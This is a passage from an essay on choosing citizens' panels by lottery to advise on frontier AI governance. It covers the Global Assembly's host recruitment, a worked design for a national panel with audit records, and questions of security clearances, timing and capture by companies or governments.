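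The evidence was weakest for the step between the two lotteries, when hosts recruited candidates. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between hosts and members. But in interviews for *Global Assembly Evaluation Report* (Curato and colleagues, 2023), some members called their hosts friends, and others knew them from work or a language course. Lockdowns had prevented many hosts from knocking on doors. A host in a Latin American city thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street, and hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard to invite random people to a political event. *The Core Assembly* (2021), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, aptly describes the selection as a mixture of "allotment and co-optation".

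The Global Assembly's *Terms of Reference for Community Hosts* asked hosts for progress questionnaires, photographs and proof that they had paid the member, but not for a list of the people they approached or those who refused. Each host received $3,500 for about five months' work, including $700 to pass on to the member, so there was little money for careful door-to-door recruitment.

A Global Assembly host also had far more power over who got a seat than a local registration office in Germany. Volunteers from any one German municipality competed with more than 2,000 others for a seat, whereas one of each host's candidates was guaranteed a seat. A host who put forward six friends would be certain to send a friend, even if the second lottery was honest.

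Curato and colleagues add that it may be unrealistic to look for strangers in communities where everybody knows each other. That is fair, and including a few friends of librarians probably did little harm to a climate declaration. But a government deciding whether to restrain its AI companies would be less willing to overlook such personal ties. It might also object that Curato, who led the evaluation, had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, although her team's report is often critical.

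The final membership matched its targets closely. For example, 32% of members did not consider climate change a global crisis, compared with a target of 33%. Yet climate denial did not feature in the discussions that the evaluators studied, and they suggest that the choice of experts may have narrowed the debate.

The organisers' next assembly, on food and climate, also used hosts. According to Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*, the organisers drew locations by lottery in September 2025 and asked each host to find five to ten candidates. The 105 members worked from January to March 2026. The process took about six months from the first lottery to the recommendations, so Landemore's chatbot consultation might not be much faster, though it could reach far more people.

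A bigger difficulty for a panel on AI is that some governments would have a stake in the outcome. Suppose that China again had 18 of 100 seats and its government secretly chose all 18 members. If the other 82 were evenly split on a proposal, those 18 would turn a tie into a vote of 59 to 41. The organiser could publish the lottery code and still not know how officials had chosen the candidates. Even members chosen at random might not feel free to disagree with their government. Publishing the results with and without each country's members would show whether one country had decided a vote, but not what that country's citizens really thought.

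Language is a smaller problem, and AI should make it easier to handle. Members in 2021 spoke more than 30 languages, and most depended on hosts to translate to and from English, with uneven results. If an assembly on AI companies used translation software, it should compare the output of several developers' tools and have people check the important passages.

Citizens' Track on AI, which campaigns to make public deliberation central to international AI governance, supports local gatherings alongside global ones. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in September it was designing a toolkit for "community assemblies", which in the Global Assembly were meetings that anyone could organise. These can bring many more people into a debate, but their conclusions should not count as votes, because a company or campaign group could organise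 as many meetings as it liked.

### A national panel from register to replacement

A single country with a good population register could avoid most of these difficulties. Suppose that 40 million people aged 16 or over live there, and that parliament asks a panel of 150 of them what risks from frontier AI the country should accept and who should decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Parliament appoints three examiners: one from the national audit office, one nominated by AI developers and one nominated by their critics. All the numbers are illustrative.

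The statistics office first freezes a copy of the register and publishes its hash. A public seed then determines which 30,000 people receive a letter, giving each resident a 1 in 1,333 chance. A developer with 20,000 employees in the country can expect 15 of them to receive one, and a campaign group with 100,000 members can expect 75.

Each letter contains a single-use code to keep out people without an invitation. If 4% volunteer, the pool has 1,200 people. The examiners remove ten under the published rules on conflicts of interest, leaving 1,190. Interviewers also question 400 people who ignored their letters, to find out whether people worried about AI were more likely to volunteer. A sample of this size is enough to detect a large difference, but not one of two or three percentage points.

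The organiser prepares a numbered list of 10,000 valid panels. The average volunteer appears on 1,261 of them and so has a 12.6% chance of selection. With leximin or Goldilocks, the limit described earlier means the organiser can round the chances to fit the list without changing anyone's by more than 150/10,000, or 1.5 percentage points. On television, a developer's representative and a prominent critic each draw two of the four digits that pick the panel.

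If members withdraw at the same rate as in Germany, 37 of the 150 seats will be empty before the first meeting. The German organisers had to contact about two people for each one who accepted, so this panel needs at least 72 alternates. A program chooses them before the first meeting, and a published rule determines who gets each vacant seat.

| Step | Record and who holds it | Objection it would answer | Objection it would leave standing |
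|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | Statistics office keeps the register; its hash and totals by age and district are public | A developer says that the list omits the region where it employs most people | A developer says that people who never use AI should not judge it |
| Invitations | Recruiter keeps the mailing list and postal receipts, with copies for the examiners; the seed is public | A developer says that the ministry wrote to its own supporters | A developer says that unions urged their members to accept |
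| Registration | Examiners keep the used codes and the reasons for each rejection; totals are public | A minister says that activists got in without invitations | A minister says that volunteers lied about their jobs or AI use |
| Quotas | Parliament publishes the targets, their sources and who proposed them before the letters go out | A developer says that officials changed the targets after seeing the pool | A developer says that officials chose the wrong characteristics |
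| Draw | Panels are public by code number; examiners keep the file that links codes to people | A minister says that the organiser redrew until it liked the panel | A minister says that 150 people have no right to speak for 40 million |
| Replacement | Alternates' codes and the rule are public; examiners keep a log of withdrawals and offers | A developer says that the organiser replaced its sympathisers | A developer says that one-sided hearings drove its sympathisers away |

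The objections in the last column need political arguments, better hearings or a different design. Some governments would object to the whole idea. In September 2026 Trump threatened to use criminal and regulatory powers against frontier AI companies that tried to slow down, according to *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026). A successful audit of the selection process will not change the mind of a president who takes that view.

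Opponents would probably attack an American panel before it had said anything. Austin cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place, so a random panel would likely start with a majority for caution. Hendrix notes that Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans, so a quota on party support would be worth having. Without one, a surplus of Democratic volunteers could push the panel towards restraint, and opponents would be right to complain.

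Companies might also argue that a panel is unnecessary because they are regulating themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are creating a body to coordinate pre-release safety tests and incident reports. It is modeled on the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, but Austin points out that no government agency would supervise it as the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the brokers. A citizens' panel could not run the safety tests, but it could recommend how much risk a model may pose and still pass. Landemore and Tang are unwilling to leave that decision to the companies.

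### Secrets and deadlines

A panel on frontier AI may need information that a company considers a trade secret or a government considers dangerous. Requiring every member to have a security clearance would let the government reject people after the lottery. Suppose that half of those drawn distrust the government, and that vetting removes 30% of them but only 10% of the others. Those who distrust the government would then make up 44% of the people remaining, down from half. Officials usually keep the reasons for such decisions secret, so the examiners might be unable to check them.

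A safer option would be to leave panel members without security clearances and have specialists read the secret material for them. Members could submit written questions to specialists chosen by opposing sides, who could publish as much of each answer as possible. The panel would have to trust the specialists on the details, which is a real loss, but officials couldn't use this arrangement to reshape the panel.

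Speed is another problem. In Germany, five months passed between the draw of municipalities and the first meeting, and the final votes came almost four months later. AI companies may release several new models in that time. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes randomly selected juries working in parallel on subjects such as safety and the economy, with another jury to resolve conflicts between them. It argues that sortition can keep up with AI because each jury can reconvene quickly.

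That is true of a panel that already exists, but lobbyists would also have longer to find and befriend its members. A better compromise may be to keep the pool of volunteers and draw a new panel from it for each question. The letters and registration take months, but the draw takes a day. The organiser would have to refresh the pool every year or so, since people move house, change jobs and lose interest.

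### Which questions to give a panel

Questions of value that suit a panel include how much risk is acceptable in return for faster medical research, whether job losses or cyberattacks should come first, and whether a regulator, a court or parliament should be able to stop a release. Experts know more about the facts behind these choices, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger other people should live with.

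Suppose evaluators estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model will help someone cause a mass killing. A panel can judge whether that risk is too high, but it is poorly placed to judge whether the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The answer might depend on test results that would be dangerous to publish. A company unhappy with the panel's threshold would probably attack the estimate instead, so the evaluators need to be as independent as the panel.

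A panel should not manage an emergency either. If a model breaks into hospital computers, officials must act before 150 people can meet. However, a panel could recommend limits in advance, such as who may order a shutdown and how long it may last without parliament's approval. Another panel could later review whether officials had kept within those limits. That review would resemble a trial, with a named company and named officials at risk of blame, so it would need stricter conflict-of-interest rules than a general discussion of priorities.

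The more power a panel has, the more someone could gain by influencing its selection. Suppose a strict recommendation would cost a company $5 billion if the government followed it, and the government follows half of such recommendations. Reducing the chance of that recommendation by one percentage point would then be worth $25 million to the company, or $50 million if the panel's decision were binding. Both amounts are far larger than the Global Assembly's entire funding, which was just under $1 million.

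A panel that advises on broad priorities probably needs only a public lottery, published totals and one independent auditor. A panel that sets a threshold a regulator must apply needs all the records in the table, examiners from opposing sides, and a way to order a redraw. A panel meant to reassure rival governments needs all of this in every country whose trust matters. The United States and China could each hold a national panel on the same question and let examiners from the other country inspect the selection. That would avoid the need for a world register, but each government would have to give foreign examiners access to its citizens' personal records, and neither is likely to do so soon.
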